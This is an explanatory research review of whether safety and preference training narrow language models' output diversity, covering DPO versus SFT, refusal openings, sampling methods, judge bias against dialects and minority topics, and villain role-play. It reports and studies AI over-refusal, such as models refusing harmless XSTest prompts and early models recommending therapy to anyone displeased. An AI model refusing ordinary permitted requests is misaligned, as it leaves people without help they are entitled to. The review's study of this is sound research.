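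Training can make a model's answers less varied by removing wrong answers to a sum or by favoring one valid proof over another. Neither loss needs a safety explanation. Stories and questions about values have no standard of correctness, so the variety lost there cannot be divided into wrong answers and valid ones.

### Zephyr and Tulu 3

Liu reaches a simpler conclusion than Karouzos and colleagues, which is that the loss happens at DPO and not at SFT. Liu first tested Alibaba's Qwen3-14B on 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite misconceptions. The base version gave ten matching answers to 1% of the questions, and the tuned version did so for 28.5%. Alibaba did not release a version trained with SFT alone, so Liu then used two open model families that include one.

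Zephyr starts from Mistral-7B and adds SFT and then DPO on about 60,000 preference pairs. Tulu 3 starts from Llama 3.1 8B and adds SFT, then DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Liu again drew ten answers to each question and grouped them by shared letter pairs.

| Stage | Questions with ten matching answers (of 200) | Average number of groups (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr: base | 0 | 9.28 |
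| Zephyr: after SFT | 3 | 8.63 |
| Zephyr: after DPO | 8 | 8.01 |
| Tulu 3: base | 0 | 9.46 |
| Tulu 3: after SFT | 0 | 9.02 |
| Tulu 3: final | 1 | 9.31 |

The case against DPO depends on Zephyr's rise from three questions to eight in the middle column, a difference of five in 200 that could easily be chance. The average number of groups uses all the data, and in Zephyr it falls by about the same amount at SFT as at DPO. In Tulu 3, it falls at SFT, then rises during the stages that include DPO and ends close to where it started.

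Liu's measurements of average entropy per token support the conclusion better. Entropy fell from 1.175 in the base model to 1.055 after SFT and 0.776 after DPO, so DPO caused the larger drop, although token entropy is not the same as variety of content.

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues report that about 111,000 of Tulu 3's 939,000 SFT prompts were about safety or about when not to comply. Zephyr's developers say in its model card that they removed the built-in alignment from their datasets, which left the model likely to produce problematic text on request. Tulu 3 had more safety training than Zephyr but lost less variety on Liu's measure. The opposite would be more likely if safety training were the main cause, but this is weak evidence because the two recipes differ in many other ways.

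Tulu 3's tuning can leave the variety of short factual answers almost unchanged and still nearly halve the variety of poems. *Verbalized Sampling* tested the 70-billion-parameter version on a poetry task at different stages of training, and the diversity score fell from 20.8% after SFT to 10.8% after DPO.

The apparent conflict between Liu and Karouzos and colleagues largely disappears when they are compared on the same task. On TruthfulQA, Olmo 3 Instruct lost 8% of the base model's diversity by the end of SFT and a further 48% at DPO, much as Liu's account predicts. That account does not predict the result for Olmo 3 Think, which lost 66% at SFT on the same questions. DPO can greatly reduce the diversity that remains after SFT, but it doesn't always do so, and narrow SFT data can remove most of the base model's diversity before DPO begins.

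Some of the remaining difference probably comes from the methods, because Liu's headline rate counts only total collapse and Liu sampled at a higher temperature.

### Templates and opening words

Chat models receive each prompt inside a *template*, a fixed pattern of markers that separates the user's words from the assistant's. Base models usually receive plain text. Yun, An and colleagues report in *The Price of Format* (2025) that the template reduces variety in open-ended writing, even at high temperatures, and that minimal formatting gives the most varied output. Comparing a base model without a template to a chat model with one therefore measures the effect of the template as well as the effect of training. The markers presumably cue the whole assistant style, which would make the template another way that SFT reduces variety.

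The first few words of an answer have a disproportionate effect on diversity. Suppose a base model gives four openings equal probability, and each leads to a different plot. If tuning raises one opening to 97% and lowers the others to 1% each, the effective number of plots falls from 4 to about 1.2, even if every later choice stays as varied as before.

This would barely change average token entropy. The entropy of the first choice falls by about 1.2, but averaged over a 300-token story, the drop is 0.004 per token. A model can therefore keep much of its uncertainty about individual words and still produce far fewer plots.

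Liu's results may partly reflect such openings, because the main experiments stopped each answer after 40 tokens. When Liu allowed longer answers from the tuned Qwen model on 50 questions, the share of questions with ten matching answers fell from 32% at 40 tokens to 10% at 100 and 8% at 200. Some of this fall occurs because longer texts are less likely to share most of their letter pairs. But five questions collapsed at every length, so similar openings don't fully explain the results.

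### Lost or only hidden

All of these studies sample answers to an ordinary prompt, so they can't distinguish a model that has lost the ability to give unusual answers from one that can still give them when asked. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested for this difference by training models to take one side on questions of cultural values.

One study used 2,953 everyday dilemmas, each with two reasonable choices, such as planning a trip in detail or leaving it open. The dilemmas cover six contrasts, including individualism against collectivism. For each contrast, the researchers trained one copy of a model towards each side, twelve in total, and tested the copies on questions not used in training. Neither side was dangerous, so any loss of diversity came from one-sided training alone.

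They measured which side a model took by default, whether it could take either side when instructed, and whether it could recognize which choice expressed a given side. The second measure, *steerability*, counts a question only if the model takes each side when instructed to, so a model that always takes the same side scores zero.

| Llama 3.1 | Takes the trained side by default | Can take either side on instruction | Recognizes both sides |
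|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 88% | 76% |
| After one-sided SFT | 100% | 0.9% | 11% |
| After a further round of recognition training | 90% | 95% | 94% |

After one-sided SFT, the model almost never followed instructions to choose the other side, and usually could no longer identify which choice that was. On multiple-choice questions, the variety therefore seems lost, not just missing from the model's default answers.

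In the last row, Dierking and colleagues trained the narrowed models only to identify which of two choices matched a described view, not to adopt one. A small number of updates raised steerability above its original level, while the models mostly kept their one-sided defaults. This quick recovery suggests that narrowing had left much of the ability intact. But recognition also ended up higher than in the original model, so the extra training probably taught something new too. Its prompts also resembled those that tested steerability.

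Free-form answers never narrowed as much as choices from a list. An AI judge scored them from 1 to 7, where 4 was neutral and 7 meant the answer fully followed the instruction. When the instruction was to argue against the trained side, the average score fell only from 6.28 to 5.12. Models that almost never picked the opposing choice from a list could still argue for it in prose.

One problem with the multiple-choice figures is that they compare the probabilities of the letters A and B, but after recognition training, seven of the twelve models gave those letters a combined probability below 20%. Steerability still averaged 95% in the other five. The training also damaged some models' writing, and about 13% of free-form answers were unusable.

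In the reinforcement learning runs, training also narrowed the models' defaults by amplifying the majority preference. Dierking and colleagues reversed the preferred answer on a quarter of the training questions to imitate a population split 75 to 25. With the weakest KL penalty, equivalent to a $\beta$ of 0.001, the models took the majority side on 93% of questions, about the same as with unanimous labels. With a split of 55 to 45, they took it on 70%.

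The formula for typicality bias shows how any majority taste can crowd out a minority one, whether in cultural values, metaphors or the endings of stories. If 75% of raters prefer one of two kinds of answer, they favor it 3 to 1, and the optimum multiplies the reference model's ratio by $3^{1/\beta}$. If the reference model is evenly split, a $\beta$ of 1 would reproduce the raters' proportions, while a $\beta$ of 0.1 would produce a ratio of 59,049 to 1.

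Deliberately one-sided training is more extreme than ordinary tuning, and Dierking and colleagues do not present it as a model of commercial assistants. The same method reduced steerability less on political survey questions, from 46% to 31%, though steerability started much lower there.

Other evidence suggests that tuning hides some variety without destroying it. According to Liu, prompting a tuned model for several answers with their probabilities, a method from *Verbalized Sampling*, recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity without retraining. Karouzos and colleagues say that changes made when a model is used cannot restore variety alone, but the change they tested was switching off written reasoning, which does not direct the model toward different answers.

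Variety that a model produces only on request may be enough for someone who wants a particular view or style, because they can ask for it. It is less useful to someone who wants ideas they would not have thought of, since they don't know what to request. Output diversity measured on ordinary prompts reflects what the second person gets.

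## Whether refusals and diversity change together

If the same mechanism produces both refusals and repetitive answers, changing how often a model refuses should also change how varied its answers are, and vice versa. Researchers can test this by changing the safety training and measuring how varied the answers to harmless prompts are, or by making answers more varied and counting refusals.

Neither test can replace the other. Suppose safety training cuts the effective number of answers to a poetry prompt from 4 to 2, and rewording the prompt brings it back to 4 while the model still refuses dangerous requests. The second test would show no link, even though safety training caused the loss. Conversely, the first test could show that safety data has no effect on variety, yet a developer could still weaken refusals by using a poor method to restore variety.

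Most of the evidence comes from the second direction. *Verbalized Sampling* and *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) changed how finished models produce answers and counted refusals. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) and *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) changed the safety examples, but they mainly measured how often models refuse, not how much their answers vary.

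Refusal counts are an imperfect measure of safety. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that fine-tuned models generally complied with risky requests more often than they gave harmful answers, so some of the compliant answers were safe. A test that counts only refusals could record a switch from refusing to giving safe advice as a loss of safety.

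### Where refusal training acts

Refusals tend to start the same way. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports how the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Google's Gemma 7B responded to 330 harmful instructions. Llama opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

To locate the effect of tuning, the researchers gave each chat model and its base model the same harmful requests with the same harmful answers, and compared their next-token probabilities at every position in the answer. The KL divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later.

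Tuning only has to make the opening words of a refusal likely, because the base models can already complete one. When the researchers began each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let the base model write the rest, the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma.

The KL divergence of a whole answer is the sum of the divergences at each token:

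$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t} \sim \pi}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

In the earlier weapon example, the reference model explained 80% of the time and declined 20% of the time, and exact filtering produced a divergence of about 1.6. If the first word settles which kind of answer follows, the entire 1.6 falls on that word, and every later token keeps its original probabilities. So a change concentrated in the opening is what an ideal filter would produce on such a prompt. (Qi and colleagues averaged over harmful answers and not over the chat model's own, so their figures don't add up to this total.)

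*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers a reason why training mostly changes the opening tokens. Once an answer has begun as a refusal, the base model already predicts the rest well, so there is little left to correct in later tokens. Supervised fine-tuning raises the correct token's score in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. If a base model opens with "I" 2% of the time, $1 - p$ is 0.98 for that token, compared with 0.05 for a later word that already has a probability of 95%.

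A change to a response's early tokens can still reduce variety, because a stock opening that spread to stories could rule out several plots at once. Whether refusal training reduces variety depends more on which prompts it affects than on which tokens. Qi and colleagues' comparison can't settle the question because it used harmful requests and its chat models had learned a general chat style as well as refusals.

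### How far harmless answers move

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, offer indirect evidence about other prompts. They trained reasoning models to recognize and refuse dangerous requests. They report that these models were safer and refused fewer harmless requests than models trained with existing methods, without losing general reasoning ability.

This result shows that safety training can leave a model's other abilities intact, but not that it usually does. The method mixes general tasks into the training and removes the part of a safety update that would make the model worse at reasoning. Training on refusals without these protections may give a different result.

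A model can lose variety and still score well on reasoning tasks, because giving one correct solution where it used to give three doesn't lower its score. A direct test would compare the model's output distributions on harmless prompts before and after safety training.

*SafeSteer* (2026) limits the safety update more narrowly, to a small set of safety-related tokens. The stated reason is that a penalty over the whole vocabulary also affects tokens the model needs for other work. On harmful prompts, it uses reverse KL because mode-seeking pushes the model towards a single, explicit refusal. Repetitive refusals are therefore intended, and they do not matter to someone who wants varied poems. The tests cover safety and general abilities such as mathematics and programming, but these can stay the same while variety falls.

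### Safety data and repeated refusals

Liu and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.2 1B, each on 100,000 examples from the Tulu 3 data, and raised the share of safety examples from 0 to 100% across the versions.

They then examined each model's *residual stream*, the running list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. They recorded this list at the final token of each prompt, before the model wrote anything, and used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the lists varied most across prompts. As the share of safety data rose, one of these directions accounted for more of the variation and turned away from the corresponding direction in the model trained without safety data. The alignment score is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, so a score of 1 means they are the same.

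| Share of safety data | Alignment score | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 63% |
| 10% | 0.94 | 74% |
| 20% | 0.91 | 79% |
| 30% | 0.89 | 81% |
| 40% | 0.85 | 84% |
| 50% | 0.82 | 86% |
| 100% | 0.75 | 97% |

In the paper's introduction, the score falls from 0.99 at 0% to 0.83 at 50%, which differs slightly from the table. A score of 0.82 corresponds to an angle of about 35 degrees.

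Safety data can't be the source of all these refusals, because the model trained without safety data refused 63% of the harmless prompts. The prompts come from XSTest, a set of safe questions worded to resemble dangerous ones, so the refusal rate for ordinary requests is probably far lower. The absolute figures are also doubtful. Elsewhere in the paper, a model trained on the ordinary Tulu 3 mixture, which includes safety data, answers 51% of XSTest prompts properly. That implies a refusal rate of about 49%, which is lower than the table's 63% for the model trained without safety data.

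The concentration that Liu and colleagues found describes how a model represents different prompts internally, whereas output diversity concerns different answers to the same prompt. A model could represent prompts along fewer directions and still write many kinds of poem. The tests also could not have measured output diversity, because they used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token and so gives only one answer per prompt.

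It is also unclear whether concentration causes the refusals. Liu and colleagues propose an extra training term, which they describe as a penalty on concentrated variation. But the formula they print is the share of all variation that lies along the few largest components, with a minus sign in front. Minimizing this term increases that share, so the formula rewards concentration. With the term added, the model answered 86% of XSTest prompts, up from 51%. If the team trained with the formula as printed, false refusals fell as concentration rose, which is the opposite of what their explanation predicts.

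Their other explanation is that safety answers are repetitive. Only 10% of the two-word sequences in Tulu 3's safety answers were distinct, compared with 21% in its general answers. But adding safety examples to a training set of fixed size adds both dangerous requests and stock refusals and removes general examples, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these changes.

Kim and Kim separated them by keeping the same dangerous requests and changing only how the refusals in the training data were written. They fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples. One version of the safety answers opened with a stock refusal and then gave reasons, while another gave only the reasons. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct are sets of harmful requests.

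| Training answers to dangerous requests | Complies, AdvBench | Complies, MaliciousInstruct | Answers harmless XSTest prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reasons | 2% | 2% | 39% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reasons | 2% | 4% | 44% |
| One of 15 varied refusals, then reasons | 2% | 2% | 55% |
| Reasons only | 2% | 6% | 71% |

The number of safety examples and the requests in them are the same in every row, yet the share of harmless prompts answered ranges from 39% to 71%. Even a friendly opening with no refusal in it greatly lowers that share when every safety answer begins with it. Repetition therefore explains a large part of the false refusals. It is unknown how much the safety data itself contributes to the 29% of harmless prompts still unanswered in the best row, because every row includes that data.

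The rise from 2% to 6% on MaliciousInstruct could mean that dropping the stock phrase makes the model slightly less safe. When GPT-5.1 judged the same comparison, the figures were 0% and 2%. On four sets of harder, adversarially worded requests, the version with the stock refusal complied 21% of the time and the version without it 20%.

Kim and Kim also tested how the effect spreads. They added the stock refusal only to answers whose requests contained a particular word, about 51 of the 256. When the word was "shoot", the model's compliance with harmless requests containing it fell from 88% to 72%. Compliance hardly changed for "drug", "kill" and "steal", though it also fell for "money". If refusals spread mainly through shared words, the model should be unlikely to refuse a request for a poem about a river.

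In one measurement, stock refusals lowered the entropy of the first token on harmful prompts and on harmless prompts that look harmful. A narrower choice of first word could plausibly reduce diversity, but results from prompts near the safety boundary provide little evidence about stories or advice in general.

### Asking for several answers at once

*Verbalized Sampling* describes a way to increase variety without any training. The prompt asks the model for five possible responses with a probability for each, and can ask for unlikely ones by requiring every probability to be below 10%. The paper argues that a tuned model has a most likely reply to each kind of request. The most likely reply to "tell me a joke about coffee" is one particular joke, but the most likely reply to a request for five jokes with probabilities is a list, which typically contains different jokes.

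They compared this with asking for one answer at a time and with asking for a plain list. The diversity scores below are average distances in meaning, expressed as percentages, across several commercial and open models. The last column shows how often six models refused 353 harmful prompts.

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 | 98.2% |
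| A list | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 | 97.2% |
| A list with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 | 97.5% |

Asking for a list of answers with probabilities raised diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times the score for single answers. Asking for a plain list produced most of that gain, about 59% for stories, 66% for poems and 89% for jokes. People also rated how different pairs of outputs were on a four-point scale. Their ratings for jokes followed a similar pattern, averaging 1.83 for single answers, 2.93 for lists and 3.01 for lists with probabilities.

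*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) casts more doubt on the value of asking for probabilities. On simple questions with many right answers, Llama 8B found 92% of them and GPT-4o 93% within 100 answers when given a plain request for all of them. With the original verbalized prompt, they found 89% and 78%. The prompt's position also affected the results. The verbalized prompt was in the system prompt, and with a plain request placed there, the models found only 83% and 76%.

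The refusal rate barely changed, falling from 98.2% to 97.5%. That is a difference of about three prompts in 353, smaller than the spread in the results. However, the share of harmful prompts that models didn't refuse rose by about 40%, from 1.8% to 2.5%, so a larger test could still find a real effect. The refusals themselves became more varied. When asked about starting a forest fire, a model declined in one response, warned that arson is illegal and dangerous in another, and appealed to respect for nature in a third.

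This is good evidence that a finished model can give more varied answers and still refuse dangerous requests. It fits the developers' account, since the most likely reply to a dangerous request is a refusal whether the user asks for one answer or five. But a model that writes a list can see its earlier items and avoid repeating them, so the gain doesn't mean that separate answers to an ordinary prompt have become more varied. We also can't tell from it which part of training made those answers repetitive.

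In the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3, DPO nearly halved the diversity of poems written from ordinary prompts. With verbalized prompts, diversity was around 30% both before and after DPO, well below the base model's 45.4%. Verbalized prompts therefore recovered most of the diversity lost during DPO, but not all of the diversity lost earlier in training.

### Temperature changes both

Raising the temperature makes answers more varied and weakens refusals. Howard and colleagues tested seven open models on 2,650 prompts from three safety benchmarks. At a temperature of 2, the models still refused an average of 91.9% of the prompts they had refused under greedy decoding.

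A higher temperature would weaken refusals under any explanation, so this doesn't support the single-mechanism claim. The claim depends on whether the extra variety requires weaker refusals, and *Refusal-Gated Decoding* suggests that it doesn't.

The method gives the two kinds of prompt different treatment:

1. The program starts writing an answer greedily and, after each token, compares the text with a list of known refusal openings.
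2. If the text stops matching every opening on the list, the program throws it away and samples a new answer from the original prompt at high temperature.
3. If the text keeps matching, the program finishes the greedy answer and returns it as the refusal.

At a temperature of 2, this preserved 98.3% of refusals, up from 91.9%. On each of the three benchmarks, every model sampled at high temperature for at least 98.1% of the prompts it would normally answer. On JailbreakBench, which pairs harmful requests with similar harmless ones, the figure was 98.7% to 100%. Because the program discards the greedy text, the sampled answers come from exactly the same distribution as before and are just as varied.

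The check usually ends after a few tokens and adds 2.2% to 4.3% to the typical response time. It works because refusals are so uniform. Of the 91 refusals Qwen2.5 7B gave to harmful JailbreakBench prompts, 87 began "I'm sorry, but I". A simple classifier could predict a refusal almost perfectly from the network's activity at the last token of the prompt, so whether the model will refuse is largely determined before sampling can produce different answers.

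Separating safe prompts from unsafe ones is harder with an outside classifier. One such classifier, Shieldstral, kept only 47% to 60% of ordinary JailbreakBench answers at high temperature. It treated many harmless requests as dangerous, and the answers to those would have lost variety for no benefit. Refusal-gated decoding avoids this by relying on the language model's own decision to answer or refuse, so it preserves that model's mistakes, including refusals of harmless prompts.

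High temperature rarely produced harmful answers to prompts that a model had answered harmlessly under greedy decoding. At a temperature of 2, between 0.7% and 1.4% of samples for these prompts were harmful. The single-mechanism claim depends on the assumption that unusual and dangerous outputs occur together in the improbable part of the distribution. Sampling much further into that part produced few dangerous answers in these tuned models, even on prompts from safety benchmarks. Safety training may already have removed some dangerous outputs, so a base model could behave differently.

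### The two-by-two test

All of these changes to prompting and sampling leave open what caused the loss during training. Answering that takes four versions of one model, with and without safety data and with and without preference tuning. Let $D_{sp}$ be the diversity of answers to harmless prompts, where $s$ is 1 if training included safety data and $p$ is 1 if it included preference tuning. The loss due to safety data is then

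$$D_{00} - D_{10} \;\text{ without preference tuning,} \qquad D_{01} - D_{11} \;\text{ with it.}$$

If safety training is the main cause, both differences should be large. If preference tuning is the main cause, both should be small, and diversity should fall as much from $D_{00}$ to $D_{01}$ as from $D_{10}$ to $D_{11}$. If safety data matters only when it takes the form of preference pairs, only the second difference should be large.

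Each cell has a diversity measurement, but the rows come from different model families, Zephyr and Tulu 3. The figures below, from *The Alignment Tax*, show how far the average number of groups among ten answers fell compared with each family's base model.

| | Supervised fine-tuning only | With preference tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no safety data (Zephyr) | −0.65 | −1.27 |
| Safety data (Tulu 3) | −0.44 | −0.15 |

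Comparing the results across a row shows what later training did to one model, although Tulu 3's final version also had reinforcement learning with automatic checks. Comparing them down a column cannot isolate the effect of safety data because the two families differ in too many other ways.

Researchers have tested how safety data affects refusals and harmful answers. Liu and colleagues varied the share of safety data in models trained with supervised fine-tuning alone, and Bai and colleagues trained preference-tuned models with and without harmlessness comparisons. Neither experiment measured how varied the answers to ordinary prompts were, so the effect of safety data on output diversity remains unmeasured for both training methods.

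Tulu 3 would be a practical place to measure whether refusals and diversity change together, because its training data and recipe are public. A team could replace the safety examples in both the supervised and the preference data with comparable ordinary ones, then repeat the two training stages. Sampling stories and advice from the original and retrained models at each stage, and testing all four models separately on dangerous requests, would measure diversity and refusals with and without safety examples in one model family.

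## Where safety training suppresses unusual but harmless text

Researchers have found that safety methods suppress particular kinds of harmless text, though no one has yet measured how safety data affects the variety of ordinary answers. The most likely cause of the suppression is misclassification. The human rater, reward model or separate filter that judges safety may mistake harmless text for dangerous text more often when the text is unfamiliar.

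### The cost of uneven mistakes

Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs, and a judge flags 95% of the dangerous ones, 10% of the unusual but harmless ones and 1% of the ordinary harmless ones. The developer removes everything the judge flags.

| | Before | Flagged | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Unusual and harmless | 1,500 | 150 | 1,350 |
| Ordinary and harmless | 8,400 | 84 | 8,316 |

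The share of harmless outputs that are unusual falls from 15.2% to 14.0%. The judge wrongly flags only a small part of the harmless text, but dangerous outputs are so rare that 71% of what it flags is harmless.

The fall in the unusual share depends on the gap between the two error rates. If the judge wrongly flags a share $a$ of the unusual outputs and a share $b$ of the ordinary ones, filtering multiplies the ratio of unusual to ordinary text by

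$$\frac{1-a}{1-b}$$

which is 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91, in the example. A judge that wrongly flagged 10% of both kinds would throw away 990 harmless outputs instead of 234, but the unusual share would stay at 15.2%.

Training on the judge's verdicts can reduce the share of unusual outputs much more than filtering by those verdicts does. Suppose the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a flag, and the model can't predict which unusual outputs the judge will flag. It can then learn only the average rewards, which are 0.90 for unusual outputs and 0.99 for ordinary ones. With a $\beta$ of 0.05, reward tilting multiplies the ratio of unusual to ordinary outputs by $e^{-0.09/0.05}$, or about 0.17, and the unusual share falls to 2.9%. If the model can predict the judge's mistakes, training removes only the outputs that the judge would flag, and the share stays at about 14%.

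These error rates are invented, and the size of the real gap depends on the judge and on the kind of text.

### Dialects and minority topics

The early evidence comes from attempts to stop language models from writing toxic text, before refusal training became standard. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested four methods on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. It measured *perplexity*, the exponential of the average negative log probability per token, which is higher when a text is harder for the model to predict.

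One detoxification method, which used a toxicity classifier to steer the model as it wrote, multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on white-aligned English before any detoxification, and almost 400 times as high with a different method at its strongest setting.

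Xu and colleagues blame the toxicity data used to train these methods. Crowdworkers who don't know African-American English often misjudge it as toxic, which is the kind of mistake the worked example assumes. The data also includes many toxic comments that attack minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" appear often in toxic text, and a classifier learns to treat them as a sign of toxicity. This can happen even if the words are common.

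Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on web text after removing documents that a classifier scored as highly toxic (*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, 2021). The strictest filter kept 22% of the documents. The model trained on those documents still produced some outputs that the classifier scored as probably toxic, and 30.2% of them contained the word "gay". Human raters found that after strong detoxification, most outputs with very high toxicity scores weren't toxic.

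Welbl and colleagues also found that detoxified models became worse at predicting text about women and ethnic minorities, and tweets in African-American English, than at predicting comparable text by or about other groups. They warn that this kind of measurement can miss severe suppression. If a filter accepts every text of $n$ tokens with a probability of at least $\epsilon$, the average loss per token (the logarithm of perplexity) rises by no more than

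$$-\frac{\ln \epsilon}{n}$$

A filter could therefore reject 99 of every 100 outputs about women while raising the loss on a 100-token text about them by at most 0.046, a small increase on the original loss of about 3.4.

Neither study measured output diversity directly. Welbl and colleagues sampled 25 continuations of each prompt but scored them for toxicity, not for how much they differed. Both studies used methods that developers have since largely replaced with preference tuning and refusals, but the same mistakes occur in current *guardrails*, classifiers that check a language model's inputs and outputs.

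*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested three guardrails on sentences from the web. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 38.1% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 21.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. For Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, the figures were 68.3% and 43.6%. Two annotators would have kept 91.3% of the guardrail-flagged sentences they read. These figures are not everyday error rates, because the identity comparison used only sentences that at least one training-data filter had already flagged, and the annotators' sample contained extra cases on which the systems disagreed.

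Individual judges also differ a good deal. *Safety-Flag* (2026) includes a sentence by someone who found coming out to their parents hard but freeing. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B flagged it, but Gemma 2 9B correctly did not.

### Reward models and African American Language

A reward model's mistakes can affect everything a language model writes after being trained with it, whereas a guardrail's mistake blocks only one output. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language. The researchers used a set of rules to translate 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, from mainstream English. They then checked how often each reward model still gave the better answer the higher score.

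Accuracy fell for all 17 reward models, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. All 17 also scored the mainstream English version of an answer higher than its African American Language translation, by an average of 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations depending on the model. Mainstream English answers scored higher even when the prompt was in African American Language, so training a language model on these scores would push it away from the user's own dialect.

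Human-written text gave much weaker results. On 2,365 pairs, mostly tweets, six reward models preferred the mainstream version, nine preferred the African American version and two had no significant preference. This test was also limited because the tweets had no prompts, so the researchers had to leave the prompt empty. But the main test relied on rule-based translation, which can produce unnatural sentences, so some of the large preference it found may be due to awkward wording rather than dialect.

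Unfamiliar wording made these reward models less accurate, sometimes too strict and sometimes too lax. One question, about where to euthanize a sick dog, had the same wording in both versions of the test. With the mainstream answers, one model scored a sympathetic reply that suggested seeing a vet above a flat refusal, but with the translated answers it scored the refusal higher. Another model scored the refusal higher when asked in mainstream English for a partner's iPhone PIN, but scored the answer that gave the PIN higher when asked in dialect.

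This study tested general reward models, trained on preferences about helpfulness as well as harm, though Dhingra cites it as evidence that reward models "trained for safety" penalize dialect. A preference for familiar prose would also lower dialect's score in a helpfulness comparison, so the study is at least as good evidence of typicality bias as of an effect of safety training. Mire and colleagues suggest that the models' preference data contained too little African American Language.

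There is also some evidence that safety training reduces dialect effects. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version that had its safeguards removed. The version without safeguards changed its style more in response to African American English, while its accuracy fell by only about one percentage point.

### Villains who are too nice

Fiction needs characters who lie, threaten and betray, so one would most expect safety training to do damage there. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had 18 models play characters from a set of 800, with 200 at each of four moral levels. The prompt described the character and the scene and told the model it was an expert actor. Another language model then took off points for anything out of character.

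| Moral level | Average score |
|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 2.71 |
| Villains | 2.62 |

Yi and colleagues conclude that safety training suppresses convincing portrayals of villains, but the scores fit that explanation only loosely. The largest drop, 0.43 points, is between flawed but good characters and egoists, who are selfish and manipulative but don't necessarily wish anyone harm. Villains, who set out to hurt people, score only another 0.09 lower. If models had learned to avoid dangerous content, villains should be much harder for them to portray than egoists. The scores fit better with models having learned to be agreeable, which would already make egoists hard to portray.

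The scores for individual traits are similar. Among the villains, the average penalty was 3.33 for cruel characters, 3.51 for ambitious ones and 3.55 for hypocritical ones. Cruelty is closer to what safety training targets than ambition is, yet the models handled cruel characters better.

The ranking of models is also ambiguous. GLM-4.6, from the Chinese company Z.ai, played villains best, scoring 2.96, although it was only tenth on a popular leaderboard of general chatbots. Four versions of Anthropic's Claude came between 10th and 16th. The researchers take this as evidence for their explanation, since Claude has a reputation for strong safety training. But DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Max took the two lowest places, and a later DeepSeek model came second. The study didn't measure how much safety training each model had received or test any base models. Villains made up only 2.6% of the characters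 in the collection that the test drew on, so models may simply have had less training on them.

The best evidence for a safety effect comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had the highest score of any model on flawed but good characters (3.37). Its score fell by 0.48 points on egoists, close to the average drop, and by another 0.33 on villains, far more than the average of 0.09. Agreeableness alone wouldn't predict that second drop.

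The way models fail to write good villains is also informative. In one scene, a scheming queen tries to talk her way into a rival's tower. GLM-4.6 wrote a tense battle of wits, while Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match with insults and physical threats. A model that avoided harmful language would be unlikely to replace subtle manipulation with threats. Yi and colleagues suggest that safety training penalizes deceit more heavily than aggression. That is possible, but helpfulness training can also discourage deceit. When Bai and colleagues collected comparisons for helpfulness, they told crowdworkers to pick the more "helpful and honest" answer.

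Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Darkness*, ran a more controlled experiment in the opposite direction. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on role-play dialogue and raised the villains' share of it from 0 to 50% in ten-point steps. As the share rose, the models scored better on role knowledge, style and playing negative characters, but steadily worse on offensiveness and bias. These safety scores came from multiple-choice questions, so they mainly measure how well a model recognizes offensive or biased text.

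The experiment is good evidence that training on villain dialogue can make a model less safe. It doesn't show whether safety training makes a model worse at playing villains, because the researchers changed the role-play data and not the safety training. They also partly avoided the trade-off by training a model to estimate first how much safety and how much characterization a reply needed. The model became safer and played its roles about as well as before. Their example of the problem is a Joker who gives detailed instructions for making a bomb, but the character could be just as frightening without them.

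As with diversity, researchers could separate the two explanations by tuning one base model with and without safety data, then having both versions play all four kinds of character. If the version without safety data already played egoists badly, safety training couldn't be the main reason. Until someone runs that test, a general agreeable style seems the better explanation for most of the drop, though safety training may further weaken the portrayal of outright villains.

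### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal is the clearest case of safety training suppressing harmless answers, because its link to the safety data is not in doubt. For example, some early Anthropic models recommended therapy to anyone who expressed displeasure. Bai and colleagues traced the problem to how they had collected and used their data. The models' harmlessness scores had reached the top of the range in the comparison data, while their helpfulness scores still had room to improve.

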